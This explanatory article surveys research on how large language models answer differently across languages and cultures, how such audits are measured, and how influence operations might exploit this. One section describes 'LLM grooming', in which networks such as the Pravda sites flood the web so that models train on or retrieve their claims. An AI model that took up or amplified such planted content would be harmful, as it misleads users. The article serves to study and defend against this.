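# Cross-lingual and cultural bias in large language models and its use in influence operations

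## What are cross-lingual and cultural bias, and why do they matter for influence operations?

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large collection of text and uses them to write new text. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar chatbots run on such models, and people who question them in different languages do not always get the same answers. *Cross-lingual bias* is a systematic difference in a model's answers to the same question when only the *prompt language* (the language the user asks in) changes. *Cultural bias* is a systematic tendency to express the values, norms or assumptions of some cultures rather than others, in any language. Governments and other organisations that try to sway foreign opinion have reasons to care about both. If a model's answers in one language depend on what people have published in that language, whoever publishes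 the most may shape those answers. A model that writes fluently in many languages can also write propaganda for audiences its user barely understands.

### One question in two languages

Suppose a mother asks a chatbot in English, "When did Russia launch its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, who is to blame for the war, and should my son go if the army calls him up?" She then opens a new conversation and asks the same questions in Russian. The two replies could differ in factual accuracy, political stance, the cultural values behind the advice, or whether the model answers at all. Discussions of chatbot "bias" often fail to separate these differences, though each requires a different kind of evidence.

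Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began on 24 February 2022. If a model's reply in Russian gives another date, or denies that Russia invaded, outside records show that it is wrong. Overall accuracy scores can miss such differences between languages. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) points out that a model could score 60% in each of two languages while failing on entirely different questions, and that a model that repeats one false answer in both languages would be perfectly consistent.

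Assigning blame is a matter of political stance, meaning a position on a contested public question. Both replies might get every date right, yet the English one might hold the Kremlin responsible while the Russian one divides the blame between the Kremlin and NATO. Researchers often test for stance with blunt statements. Ülgen (2025), in *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave several models sentences such as "NATO is a threat to Russia" and asked for a firm position so that they would not only list arguments on both sides. Stance is hard to separate from accuracy in practice, since a reply can favor one side purely through its choice of true facts.

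Whether the son should go is a question of cultural values. One reply might be based on his own conscience and the other on what he owes his family or his country. The replies can differ in this way without either containing a factual error or following a party line. A model that gave the same American-flavoured advice in every language would show cultural bias but no cross-lingual bias.

The model might also decline to answer in one of the languages. Researchers call this a *refusal*, and it is easy to mistake for a stance. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions, 48 of them with "yes". That is 80% of its answers but 48% of all the questions, so a scorer who counts refusals as "no" makes a model that usually answers "yes" look evenly divided. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which compares models' answers on Swiss votes in German, French, Italian and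 Romansh, excludes refusals from that comparison and analyses them separately. A refusal in Russian still keeps the information from the mother unless she reads English.

One conversation cannot establish a systematic difference, because a chatbot may answer differently when the same person repeats the question. Researchers therefore usually run an *audit*, a test that puts a fixed set of questions to a model from outside and codes the answers. For example, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) entered the same 13 prompts into four separate instances of each of four chatbots, in both Manchester and Bern, which gave them 416 responses to code. Some audits use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers, to do the coding. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026)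 used three such judges to mark free-text answers about the news.

### Why English weighs most

Such differences arise partly from how developers build chatbots. In *pretraining*, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a word in passages from a very large collection of documents. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the right prediction more likely. This process doesn't label documents as true or false, so the model learns the claims that are common in them, and these often differ between languages.

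English supplies the largest share of those documents. It is the language of 49.7% of the websites whose language the web-survey service W3Techs (2026) could identify. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) found that it made up 43% of a sample from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. Developers then increase English's share further. Takase and Honda estimate that English makes up 92% of the pretraining text for Meta's Llama 3.1, 75% for Google's Gemma 3 and 73% for Alibaba's Qwen 3, where Chinese makes up most of the rest. Russian, the second most common language in their Common Crawl sample at almost 10%, falls to 0.4% in Llama 3.1. These estimates are rough. Few developers publish their language mix, so Takase and Honda had small versions of each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and counted the languages. For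 Llama 2, whose developers did disclose the mix, this method ranked the languages roughly correctly.

Developers' incentives partly explain the tilt toward English. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests rise with the total amount of training, mostly regardless of language, so according to Takase and Honda, a developer who wants better scores has little reason to add more Russian or Swahili text. Common Crawl says English is overrepresented in its archive, and since December 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to submit web addresses.

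*Post-training* follows a model's initial training and shapes how it answers, for example by using human ratings of its responses. It trains the model to follow instructions and teaches it when to hedge, commit to an answer, or refuse. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) describe post-training as still predominantly English-centric. Translation is an easy way to produce examples in other languages, and Dhaliwal and colleagues used it to build one of their datasets, but translated examples keep the assumptions of the originals, so a question about American law is still about American law when it is translated into Japanese.

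Neither stage covers recent events. For those, a chatbot depends on *retrieval*, which means fetching web pages or documents when a question is asked and drawing on them in the answer. The system turns the question into search queries, ranks the results and passes some of the pages to the model, which writes a reply and cites sources. Several of these steps can favor English sources. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Often Switches To English In Fan-Out Queries* reports a count by the analytics firm Peec AI in which 43% of ChatGPT's background searches were in English, including many for questions in other languages. The pattern may not hold for other services, since Search Engine Land compared the pages that different services cite and found a clear tilt toward English in ChatGPT but mostly not in Microsoft's Copilot or Google's AI search. When given documents in several languages,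 a model tends to cite the English ones, according to *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025).

If the search draws on English sources, the Russian reply to the mother's question may agree more with the English one but miss Russian-language reporting on call-up rules. The search may also run into a *data void*, a subject with so few reliable sources that unreliable ones dominate the results. Alyukov and colleagues take the term from research on search engines and apply it to chatbots that use them. A subject with ample coverage in English may be a data void in Romansh.

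### When a different answer is the right one

A careful adviser would vary some answers to suit the person asking. If the son lives in Russia, Russian law governs his call-up, and a summary of American draft rules would be useless to his mother. A person in distress needs a crisis line that works in their own country. Etiquette also varies, because a reply in Russian has to use either a formal or a familiar "you", while English has no such distinction. Facts such as the date of the invasion should stay the same in every answer.

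Medical researchers disagree about whether a model should give the same answer in every language. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, divide their field into a consistency camp, which holds that a correct answer is correct in any language, and an adaptation camp, which holds that good advice depends partly on local norms. Each view fits some questions. A drug works the same way in every country, but guidelines can differ even where doctors share the same research. American osteoporosis guidelines combine bone density with a risk calculator of about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool that includes bone density, age, gender and about fifty other variables. Bui and colleagues add that no medical benchmark yet separates questions that should have one answer from those that may have several,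 and that neither camp has tested whether its policy leaves users better off.

Language also reveals little about where a person is. Bui and colleagues note that a question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Similarly, a mother writing in Russian may live in Moscow, Almaty or Brooklyn. If she names a country, it is sound to adapt the answer to it, but adapting to her language alone is a guess and can slide into stereotype. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this risk when it asks whether a model reflects the diversity within a language community or only its most common associations.

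For opinions, *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies* proposes a stricter rule that a model should not change its stance on a subjective topic just because the same user switches languages. A model can follow this rule without fitting its answers to the user, for example by giving a Mexican user the typical US answer in every language.

The rule suggests a workable test, which is to keep the mother and her circumstances the same and change only the language. If the facts the model gives change, at least one answer is wrong. If its verdict on who is to blame changes systematically, the model shows cross-lingual bias, whichever verdict one prefers. If her country changes instead, she may need different advice about law, services or manners. Advice about duty and conscience fits the test less well, because people disagree about whether a chatbot should reflect local opinion, and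 in some countries state pressure partly shapes that opinion. A different answer in another language also doesn't prove that the model is reasoning from another culture's perspective, because the wording of a translation can change an answer by itself. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) therefore treats language primarily as a factor in measurement.

### Two routes for an influence operation

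An *influence operation* is an organised attempt, often covert, to shift what a target audience believes or does on behalf of a state or other sponsor. A 2019 literature review on the Carnegie Endowment's website found no common terminology and argued for a broader definition. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), which grew out of a collaboration between OpenAI and two university research centres, uses a narrower one. It counts only covert or deceptive efforts, so a falsehood posted in good faith need not qualify. The definition doesn't depend on who the actor is or whether the message is true, so an accurate article under a false byline can be part of an influence operation.

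Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* grades campaigns by how clearly an audience can see where they come from. Chatbots complicate that grading because they may repeat a state newspaper's claim with no sign of its origin, while someone reading the newspaper itself can see whose it is. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare this effect to laundering in *State media control influences large language models*.

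One way to exploit models is *LLM grooming*, which means publishing large amounts of text in the hope that models will learn or retrieve it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, credits the phrase to the American Sunlight Project and applies it to the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites. Text meant for retrieval can reach users once a search engine has indexed it, but a chatbot's operator can exclude it by blocking the domain. Text meant for pretraining must be readable by web crawlers and pass the developer's filters, and it can only affect models trained afterward. Once a model has learned it, DFRLab argues, only a full and very expensive retraining removes it. Ten thousand planted pages would be a negligible share of the English documents in a training set, but they might be a visible share of everything written on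 one subject in a small language. Experiments would have to test whether a share that size changes a model's answers.

Propagandists can also use models to write for audiences whose language and culture they know poorly. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* anticipated that a model might write more effective messages than propagandists who lack that knowledge, and that its output might be harder to discover because each run yields new wording. Cultural bias works against the propagandist, because a model trained mostly on English text may write grammatical Swahili that argues from American assumptions, and Kenyan readers may notice.

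Much of the text that shapes a model's answers was not aimed at models. Governments manage their own press for domestic reasons, and web crawlers collect the result. *State-coordinated media* is news text that a government scripts or selects, whoever publishes it, and Waight and colleagues find that it leaves traces in models. They compare this to data poisoning, the corruption of a model through its training text, except that it requires no intent. They believe the influence so far has been unintentional. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a plain-language account of the same research, they add that they have no evidence of past deliberate attempts by governments but every reason to expect them in the future. A government can also influence a model directly by regulating its developer, as China can with the Chinese company DeepSeek, but outsiders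 cannot.

An operation can also intend to influence models without having much effect. DFRLab is almost certain that the Pravda network's operators mean to shape what models say, while Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots may cite such sites because of a data void, a lack of better sources. Both could be right, since a publisher may try to influence models but be cited only for that reason. Alyukov and colleagues also allow that someone may create a void on purpose. Blocking a domain keeps a known network out of search results, but it doesn't affect scripted news that ordinary websites have copied. A data void closes only when someone publishes reliable reporting in the language of people's questions.

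## How are differences between languages measured, and what can go wrong?

To test whether prompt language changes a model's answers, researchers can ask the model to tick a box, vote on a proposal or write an article, which people or other models can then grade. The method can change the result, so a claim about a model's politics in Spanish or Thai depends partly on how the model was tested. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* gave eight leading models both a Swiss election questionnaire and real Swiss ballot questions. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but mostly with center and center-right parties on the ballot questions.

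### Agree-or-disagree questionnaires

The Political Compass is an online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose from strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree, with no neutral option. Weighted sums of their choices produce two scores between −10 and +10, an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian.

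In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the official English and Spanish versions of the test to three OpenAI models and to recent models from Qwen and Mistral. All five scored as economically left and socially libertarian in both languages, but most models' positions shifted between languages, in different directions. In Spanish, GPT-3.5 moved 1.05 points to the economic right and GPT-4o moved 0.28 points to the left. As a result, GPT-4o was to the right of GPT-3.5 in English but to its left in Spanish. On the social scale, GPT-5.2 was 0.58 points more libertarian in Spanish, while Qwen was 0.38 points more authoritarian. Mistral showed no detectable shift on either scale.

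How large these shifts are depends on what they are compared with. GPT-3.5's economic shift equals 88% of the average distance between the three OpenAI models, but 5.7% of the full range of economic scores in the study. That is enough to change how models rank, but far too little to move a model into a different political camp.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (September 2026) gave the Compass to eight open models (Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, in several sizes) in 14 languages. For each version of a model, it sampled 300 combinations of language, instruction wording, answer format, option order and other details. Language often moved the scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, and instruction wording and answer format also had sizeable effects. In every language, models told to play a left-wing libertarian stayed closer to that corner of the Compass than to the opposite one.

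The same researchers reconstructed the scoring formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the Compass website. This let them calculate how a model would score if it ignored the statements. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", gets a social score of +4.36, which looks firmly authoritarian. A model that answers at random scores near the center and looks moderate. If a model reads Slovenian poorly and falls back on the first option, a careless audit would report that it becomes authoritarian in Slovenian. *Navigating the digital spectrum* guards against this by reversing the order of the options and the answer labels and averaging the results.

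A more fundamental objection is that a model's forced choices may not match what it says when it writes freely. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that 10 of 12 earlier studies had used prompts that forced models to pick one of the four options. Without such prompts, none of the ten models they tested gave a valid answer to every statement, and several gave none at all, usually explaining that an AI has no personal opinions. They then asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model to write freely, for example in a blog post, while still taking a clear side. On 19 of the 62 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed when it picked an option and mostly disagreed when it wrote freely. Both models date from 2023, so the exact rates are out of date, but the objection still applies to newer audits that force a choice, including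 the Spanish-English comparison.

### Real ballot questions

Swiss referendums offer more concrete questions, and the government publishes its voter information in all four national languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* used the official summaries of 48 federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026, and instructed each model to answer only yes or no. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 47 of the 48 votes (97.9%), Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.8%, Llama 4 Maverick on 58.3% and Mistral Large on 50.0%.

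A consistency rate should be compared with the rate expected by chance, which is higher for a model that favours one answer. A model that picked yes or no at random with equal probability in each of four languages would give four matching answers 12.5% of the time. If it instead had a 90% chance of picking no, its answers would match 66% of the time. In the Swiss study, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 Plus both scored 83.3%, but Qwen said yes to about half the questions and Grok to between 6% and 17%, depending on the language. Qwen's score is therefore better evidence of stable answers.

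Memorization may also raise accuracy. GPT-5.4's German answers matched the public's decision on 97.9% of the votes, and a model that has memorized a result from news coverage can repeat it in any language. The study found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but it had few such votes to test.

Mistral's results show how much the choice of measure matters. Levy Yeyati and colleagues detected no difference between its English and Spanish scores, while the Swiss study found that its answers differed between languages on half the votes. The studies used different languages and may have used different versions of Mistral. Their calculations also differ. If a model switches from agree to disagree on one Compass statement and the opposite way on another, the two changes can cancel out in its score, but a consistency rate counts both.

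### Open-ended writing

People rarely ask chatbots to answer multiple-choice questions, so some audits collect ordinary prose. The most elaborate, *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), had 11 models write in 16 languages on 14 topics, from gender and immigration to public transport. Each combination of model, language and topic is a *cell*, such as Kimi K2 writing about climate change in Greek, which makes 11 × 16 × 14 = 2,464 cells. In each cell the model wrote 10 passages for a position, 10 against it and 10 meant to be neutral, about 74,000 passages in total.

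The researchers built each prompt by combining one of five sentence frames, one of five aspects of the topic and one of five expressions for the requested stance. An English example is "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies." They randomly drew 10 of the 125 possible prompts for each side of a topic.

Next they turned each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate model assigns so that similar texts get similar numbers. Within each cell, they trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish the 10 passages in favor from the 10 against, which gave every cell its own scale from −1 (against) to +1 (for). The classifier then scored the 10 neutral passages, and their average score is the cell's *neutral point*. They repeated this with three embedding models and combined the standardized results.

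Suppose Kimi's neutral articles in Greek read much like its Greek articles arguing for environmental policies, while its neutral articles in English fall halfway between its English articles for and against them. Its neutral point has then moved with the language. The method needs no outside definition of left and right, which avoids a common complaint about the Compass. But it measures only where the neutral articles fall relative to the other two kinds, so it would miss a shift that made all three greener in Greek by the same amount.

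### How 62% becomes 7.4%

Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average, and a *variance decomposition* divides that spread among its sources. With L for language, T for topic and M for model, the formula for the neutral passages is:

Total variance = σ²(L) + σ²(T) + σ²(M) + σ²(L×T) + σ²(M×L) + σ²(M×T) + σ²(M×L×T) + σ²(within cells)

A single letter stands for an average effect, such as a language that leans toward "for" on every topic. A × marks an *interaction*, an effect that appears only in particular combinations. For example, neutral passages on democracy lean furthest toward "for" in Arabic and furthest toward "against" in Japanese, but on AI regulation the Japanese passages lean further toward "for" than the Arabic ones. The last term covers differences among the 10 neutral passages in a single cell, and the other terms are *systematic* variance.

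| Source | Share of total variance | Share of systematic variance |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 1.01% | 8.4% |
| Language × topic | 6.42% | 53.6% |
| Topic | 3.13% | 26.1% |
| Model | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| Model × language | 0.26% | 2.2% |
| Model × topic | 0.06% | 0.5% |
| Model × language × topic | 1.07% | 8.9% |
| Within cells | 88.02% | – |

Amayuelas and colleagues count the first two rows as language-related. Together they make up 7.43% of the total variance, and dividing that by the systematic share, 11.98%, gives the headline figure of 62% of systematic variance. The four rows that involve the model add up to 1.43% of the total, or 12% of systematic variance, so the paper reports that language matters about five times as much as the choice of model. But because systematic variance is only 12% of the total, language accounts for only about 7.4% of all the variation between passages.

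The 7.4% is the better guide for someone reading a single reply, while the 62% describes the pattern that remains once the noise is removed. Averaging several passages reduces the noise and moves language's share from the first figure toward the second. The mean of 10 passages has about a tenth of the within-cell variance, or 8.8 instead of 88, so language accounts for roughly 36% of the variation between cell averages. Language has a small effect on any one passage, but the effect is consistent enough to show clearly over many.

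Most of the remaining variation comes from the prompts. The 10 neutral passages in a cell answered 10 different prompts, with different genres, aspects and phrasings. To check whether chance in the writing process caused the variation instead, the researchers reran the neutral prompts on five models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word. The within-cell share of variation barely changed, from 87.3% to 86.8%. It is hard to predict which prompts will matter, because the sentence frame, aspect and stance expression together explain only 6% of the variation within cells.

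Three people checked the neutral points by reading passages in English, Spanish, Greek or Russian and rating them from strongly against to strongly for, without seeing the classifier's scores. Their ratings of individual passages correlated with the scores at 0.31 to 0.37, while the two English raters' ratings correlated with each other at 0.64. When averaged by topic, the correlation with the classifier rose to between 0.51 and 0.77. This is decent evidence that the method ranks topics within a language roughly as readers do. It is weaker support for the main finding, because no rater compared passages across languages and nobody checked the other twelve languages, which include Arabic, Chinese and Thai.

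### Is it the language or the translation?

Claude Opus 4.7 translated the stock of phrases from English into the other 15 languages once, and every model received those same translations. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of one particular set of wordings. They also found that the average pattern of ten models predicts the eleventh model's pattern fairly well, with a mean correlation of 0.61. This might be because the languages themselves shift the models in similar directions, or because all 11 models reacted to the same odd phrases.

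A small translation error could seriously distort the measurement. For example, one English expression for the "against" side is "critical of". If a translator mistook it for "critical to", the model would write in favor of the policy instead of against it, and one end of that cell's scale would be wrong. A language model that checked the translations flagged a possible reversal in 29 of the 225 stance expressions, but human reviewers have not finished checking how many are real errors. As a partial test of how much wording matters, the researchers measured the effect of replacing one neutral expression with another, such as "about" with "regarding". This moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, while changing the language moved it by 0.284. Translation differences could therefore explain a good part of the language effect, but to explain all of it, they would have to move the neutral point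 considerably more than a change of synonym does.

Official translations help, but they may still not be equivalent to the original. Levy Yeyati and colleagues acknowledge this about the English and Spanish versions of the Compass as psychological tests. They repeated the comparison in French, found shifts there too, and concluded that translation quirks were not the cause. This does not follow, because the French version is also a translation and may have quirks of its own. A stronger test would use two independent translations into the same language. If a model's answers to the two versions differ from each other as much as they differ from its English answers, the audit has measured the effect of wording rather than language.

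### Blind comparison and the win rate

People find it easier to say which of two texts is better, or further left, than to score a single text. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) placed 100 arguments on a political scale by asking which argument in a pair was further left or right, then applying a Bradley–Terry model. This model gives each argument a strength, and an argument's chance of winning a comparison is its own strength divided by the sum of both arguments' strengths.

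In a fair comparison, judges don't know where the texts came from. The public voting site that accompanies *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, hides the models' names, randomizes which text appears on the left and counts ties as draws. Blinding is harder across languages, because voters can see which language a text is in. To compare answers to Chinese and English prompts, researchers have to put both into one language, and voters could reject an answer because it was translated clumsily.

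The usual summary is the *win rate*. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines it as the probability that a rater prefers one model's response to another's, averaged over prompts and over the responses each model might give. Researchers estimate it by counting, often with a tie as half a win:

Win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ comparisons

If prompt language made no difference to quality, each language's answers should win half of the comparisons, so the null value is 50%. Randomly placing the answers on the left or right keeps a preference for one side from shifting this baseline, since even a rater who always chose the left answer would produce a win rate of about 50%.

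Whether a 55% win rate reflects a real difference depends partly on the number of comparisons. With 100 independent comparisons and no true difference, the win rate falls between roughly 40% and 60% in 19 cases out of 20. With 1,000 comparisons, the range narrows to between 47% and 53%. The range is wider when the same few people or prompts supply many of the comparisons. A 50% win rate can also hide differences, for instance if raters prefer the Chinese answers on medicine and the English ones on law.

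### When a model does the grading

Human raters are slow and expensive, and few research teams can find them for 16 languages, so many teams use an LLM as the judge. LLM judges are known to tend to give higher scores to the answer that comes first, to longer answers and to text generated by the same model. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used an LLM judge in multilingual work or for languages with little training data. Fifteen relied on a single family of models. Twenty-three had checked the judge against human or reference answers in at least one language, but not always in the language that needed checking. One team built a judge for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English.

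A model that performs well in English may not perform well in other languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models as judges in 25 languages and measured how consistent their verdicts were across languages. Average agreement was about 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was lowest in languages with little training data. Larger models did not solve the problem. A judge that reads Estonian poorly might miss a clumsy or false sentence and score the answer as highly as a good English one, which would hide the gap an audit was meant to find.

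LLM judges can also favor their own model's text, as Amayuelas and colleagues found in a separate part of their study. An LLM judge read each model's passages for and against a position and decided whether the model had helped both sides equally. Of the three judges they tested, Cohere's Command A rated its own texts even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges rated those same texts. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed almost no such bias, but Gemini rated 14.1% of the pairs lopsided and GPT-5.4-mini only 2.8%, a fivefold difference from the choice of judge alone. The researchers chose Gemini after reading 12 of the disputed pairs and agreeing with its ratings on 11. All three judges identified gender, immigration and climate change as the topics with the most lopsided pairs, and that ranking deserves more trust than either percentage.

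### Refusals, single samples and retired models

Refusals can distort comparisons between languages. Mistral answered yes to 17% of the ballot questions in German and 82% in Romansh, but it refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on about 28 answers. If the refusals counted as no, the Romansh figure would be about 48%. Refusals can also make a model look more consistent. The Swiss study excludes them from its consistency rate, so a model that refuses a question in one language has one fewer answer that could disagree with the others.

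In open-ended writing, refusals can distort the scale, because a passage meant to argue against a policy may contain only an apology. GPT-5.4-mini declined 256 requests to argue against a position and 107 to argue for one. When Amayuelas and colleagues removed the affected cells, language's share of systematic variance rose from 62% to 69.5%, so refusals did not cause the large share they had found.

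Most screenshots that people post as proof of bias are weak evidence because they rely on a single sample. If a chatbot answers a question about immigration differently in Turkish and German, its answers to two differently worded versions in Turkish might have differed just as much. Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Even 10 passages are too few to place one model on one topic in one language. When Amayuelas and colleagues split the 10 neutral passages for each such combination into two halves, the correlation between the halves was only 0.40, compared with 0.87 after they averaged over all 11 models. Setting the temperature to 0, as the Swiss study did, makes an answer repeatable but still tests only one wording.

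Results also go out of date as models are replaced. *Same Model, Different Politics?* reports its largest shifts for GPT-3.5, which in French moved 2.2 points to the economic right and 2.5 points toward authoritarianism. GPT-5.2 showed no detectable economic shift in French and became 0.7 points more libertarian. OpenAI has replaced GPT-3.5 several times, so its figures don't describe today's chatbots. Vague model names make such changes harder to track. Amayuelas and colleagues accessed one of their models through the label "mistral-large-latest", which points to whatever version is current, so a later team that uses the same label may test a different model.

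### A checklist for reading an audit

- Find the exact question and the answers the model was free to give. If it had to choose a side, the result may not carry over to what it writes when nobody forces a choice.
- See who translated the prompts and whether anyone tried a second translation. If not, read "language" as "language plus this wording".
- Count the wordings as well as the repetitions. Fifty runs of one prompt still test one prompt.
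- When a paper reports a percentage of variance, ask what the whole is. In *Clash of Languages*, 62% and 7.4% describe the same effect.
- Compare the result with chance, which is 50% for a win rate and 12.5% for four matching coin tosses. If the model nearly always gives the same answer, the chance level for matching answers is much higher.
- Look for refusal rates in each language and for how the researchers counted them.
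- If a model did the grading, look for human checks in the languages at issue and for a second judge from another developer.
- Note the model's exact version and the date of the test, and check whether people still use it.

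## Does a model take different political positions in different languages?

Models take different positions on some subjects. Recent models side less firmly with Ukraine when asked in Russian than in Ukrainian, and in one large test four models wrote more favorably about China in Chinese than in English. Researchers have found few differences on everyday policy questions in Western European languages. Some published effects shrink when researchers account for a model's tendency to agree or praise more in one language. Others may reflect the country where the developer is based rather than the language of the question.

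### Writing about China and the United States

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) gave ordinary writing requests to two American models (OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-3). They sorted 13,374 news articles by topic and picked 30 issues from American coverage of China and 30 from Chinese coverage of the United States. They framed each issue in three ways and inserted each version into 100 templates, such as a request for a letter to one's boss or for the outline of a report. This produced 36,000 prompts across two languages, and each model answered all of them.

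An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labeled each reply as only positive, mostly positive, neutral, mostly negative, only negative or a refusal. Lim and Röttger chose it because its labels matched those of human readers most closely on 500 sample replies, and did so about equally well in both languages. The table, calculated from their results, shows the percentage of positive replies minus the percentage of negative ones.

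| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen-3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

On the China issues, every model was 17 to 43 points more positive when prompted in Chinese. On the US issues, the shifts were smaller and depended on the developer. Chinese prompts made the two Chinese models more negative and the two American models slightly more positive. Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts favor China and disfavor the United States, but on these totals the second part is true only of the Chinese models.

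The labels record a reply's sentiment toward the issue, which can differ from its sentiment toward the country. For example, the US list includes the resumption of a summit between China, Japan and South Korea, and praising that summit does not amount to praising the US. All four models also wrote more "only positive" replies in Chinese on both lists. For GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 10.2% to 18.5% on US issues and from 6.0% to 22.1% on China issues. Some of the shift on China may therefore come from a more enthusiastic style in Chinese, but the larger rise on China issues suggests that style is not the only cause.

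To compare the effect of language with that of the developer's country, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This number is 0 when two sets of labels have the same mix and grows as the mixes diverge. Averaged over the issues, it was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between American and Chinese models, a small but statistically significant lead for language. The balance varied by issue:

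- Language had the larger effect on many China-related issues, such as the country's pandemic response and its push for technological self-reliance. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly neutral texts about Xi Jinping's approach to governance in English, but most often supportive ones in Chinese.
- The developer's country had the larger effect on several US-related issues, including economic policy and American influence in Latin America.

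According to the paper's abstract, language dominates especially on sovereignty and human rights. Tibet and the treatment of Uyghurs were among the five China issues on which DeepSeek's replies differed most between languages. But models from different countries also differed on these two issues, with the American ones more critical, so language only partly explains the differences.

### Rating the world's leaders

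Models' ratings of politicians show a similar lift in Mandarin. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 39 opinion-survey questions about the leaders of 197 countries, such as whether the leader can get things done. They converted the answers to a favorability score from −1 to +1. All eight models rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for these leaders, for example, rose from −0.15 in English to +0.05 in Mandarin.

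However, six of the eight models also rated democratic leaders higher in Mandarin. Averaged over all eight, authoritarian leaders gained 0.17 and democratic leaders gained 0.10, so more than half of the authoritarian leaders' gain reflected higher ratings for leaders in general. Every model rated democratic leaders above authoritarian ones in both languages, but the average lead fell from 0.17 to 0.11 in Mandarin. The lead grew slightly for Gemini and xAI's Grok 3.

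The same study used the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire meant to detect authoritarian attitudes. A model's score is its average agreement with 30 statements, one of which is "An insult to our honor should always be punished." All eight models scored higher in Mandarin, four of them significantly. But agreement always counts as authoritarian, so a model that agreed more readily with statements of any kind in Mandarin would also score higher.

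The study's third test avoids that problem because it has no rating scale. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked eight models to name role models for 222 nationalities, then used an LLM judge to identify which of the political figures named were authoritarian. The share was 36% in English and 42% in Mandarin, and it was higher in Mandarin for seven of the eight models. The difference is modest, but a general tendency to agree or to praise cannot easily explain it.

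### The war in Ukraine

For *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) held two conversations with ChatGPT 5.2 in January 2026, one in Russian and one in Ukrainian. In each, he linked to the English version of an open letter from Ukrainian civic groups and asked the model to translate it, explain its political meaning and describe the people who signed it. The groups had published the letter in May 2019, just after Volodymyr Zelensky took office with 73% of the vote. It listed "red lines" for the new president, such as delays in joining NATO.

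In both conversations, the model got the basic facts right, including the date, the kinds of groups that signed and the election result, but its judgments differed. In Russian, it called the signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision" and concluded that the letter was not really a defense of democracy. In Ukrainian, it called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" and described the letter as a classic example of citizens restraining power from below. Smirnov notes that the Russian wording resembles the way Russian state media portray Ukrainian civic groups.

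Smirnov acknowledges that one conversation per language is too few to establish such a difference. The model also translated the letter before analyzing it, so its word choices in the translation may have influenced the analysis. Smirnov has since revised the paper. According to PulseAugur's AI-generated summary, *LLM analysis of political documents shifts with prompt language*, both ChatGPT and Claude Opus framed the letter more negatively in Russian, to different degrees.

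Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, provides much stronger evidence. In September 2026 he had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with 20 statements about the war in 112 languages, ten times each, for a total of 67,200 ratings. The statements came in pairs. One pair blamed the war on NATO's expansion or on Russia's expansionist foreign policy, which is close to what the mother in the opening example wanted to know. The score for a language is:

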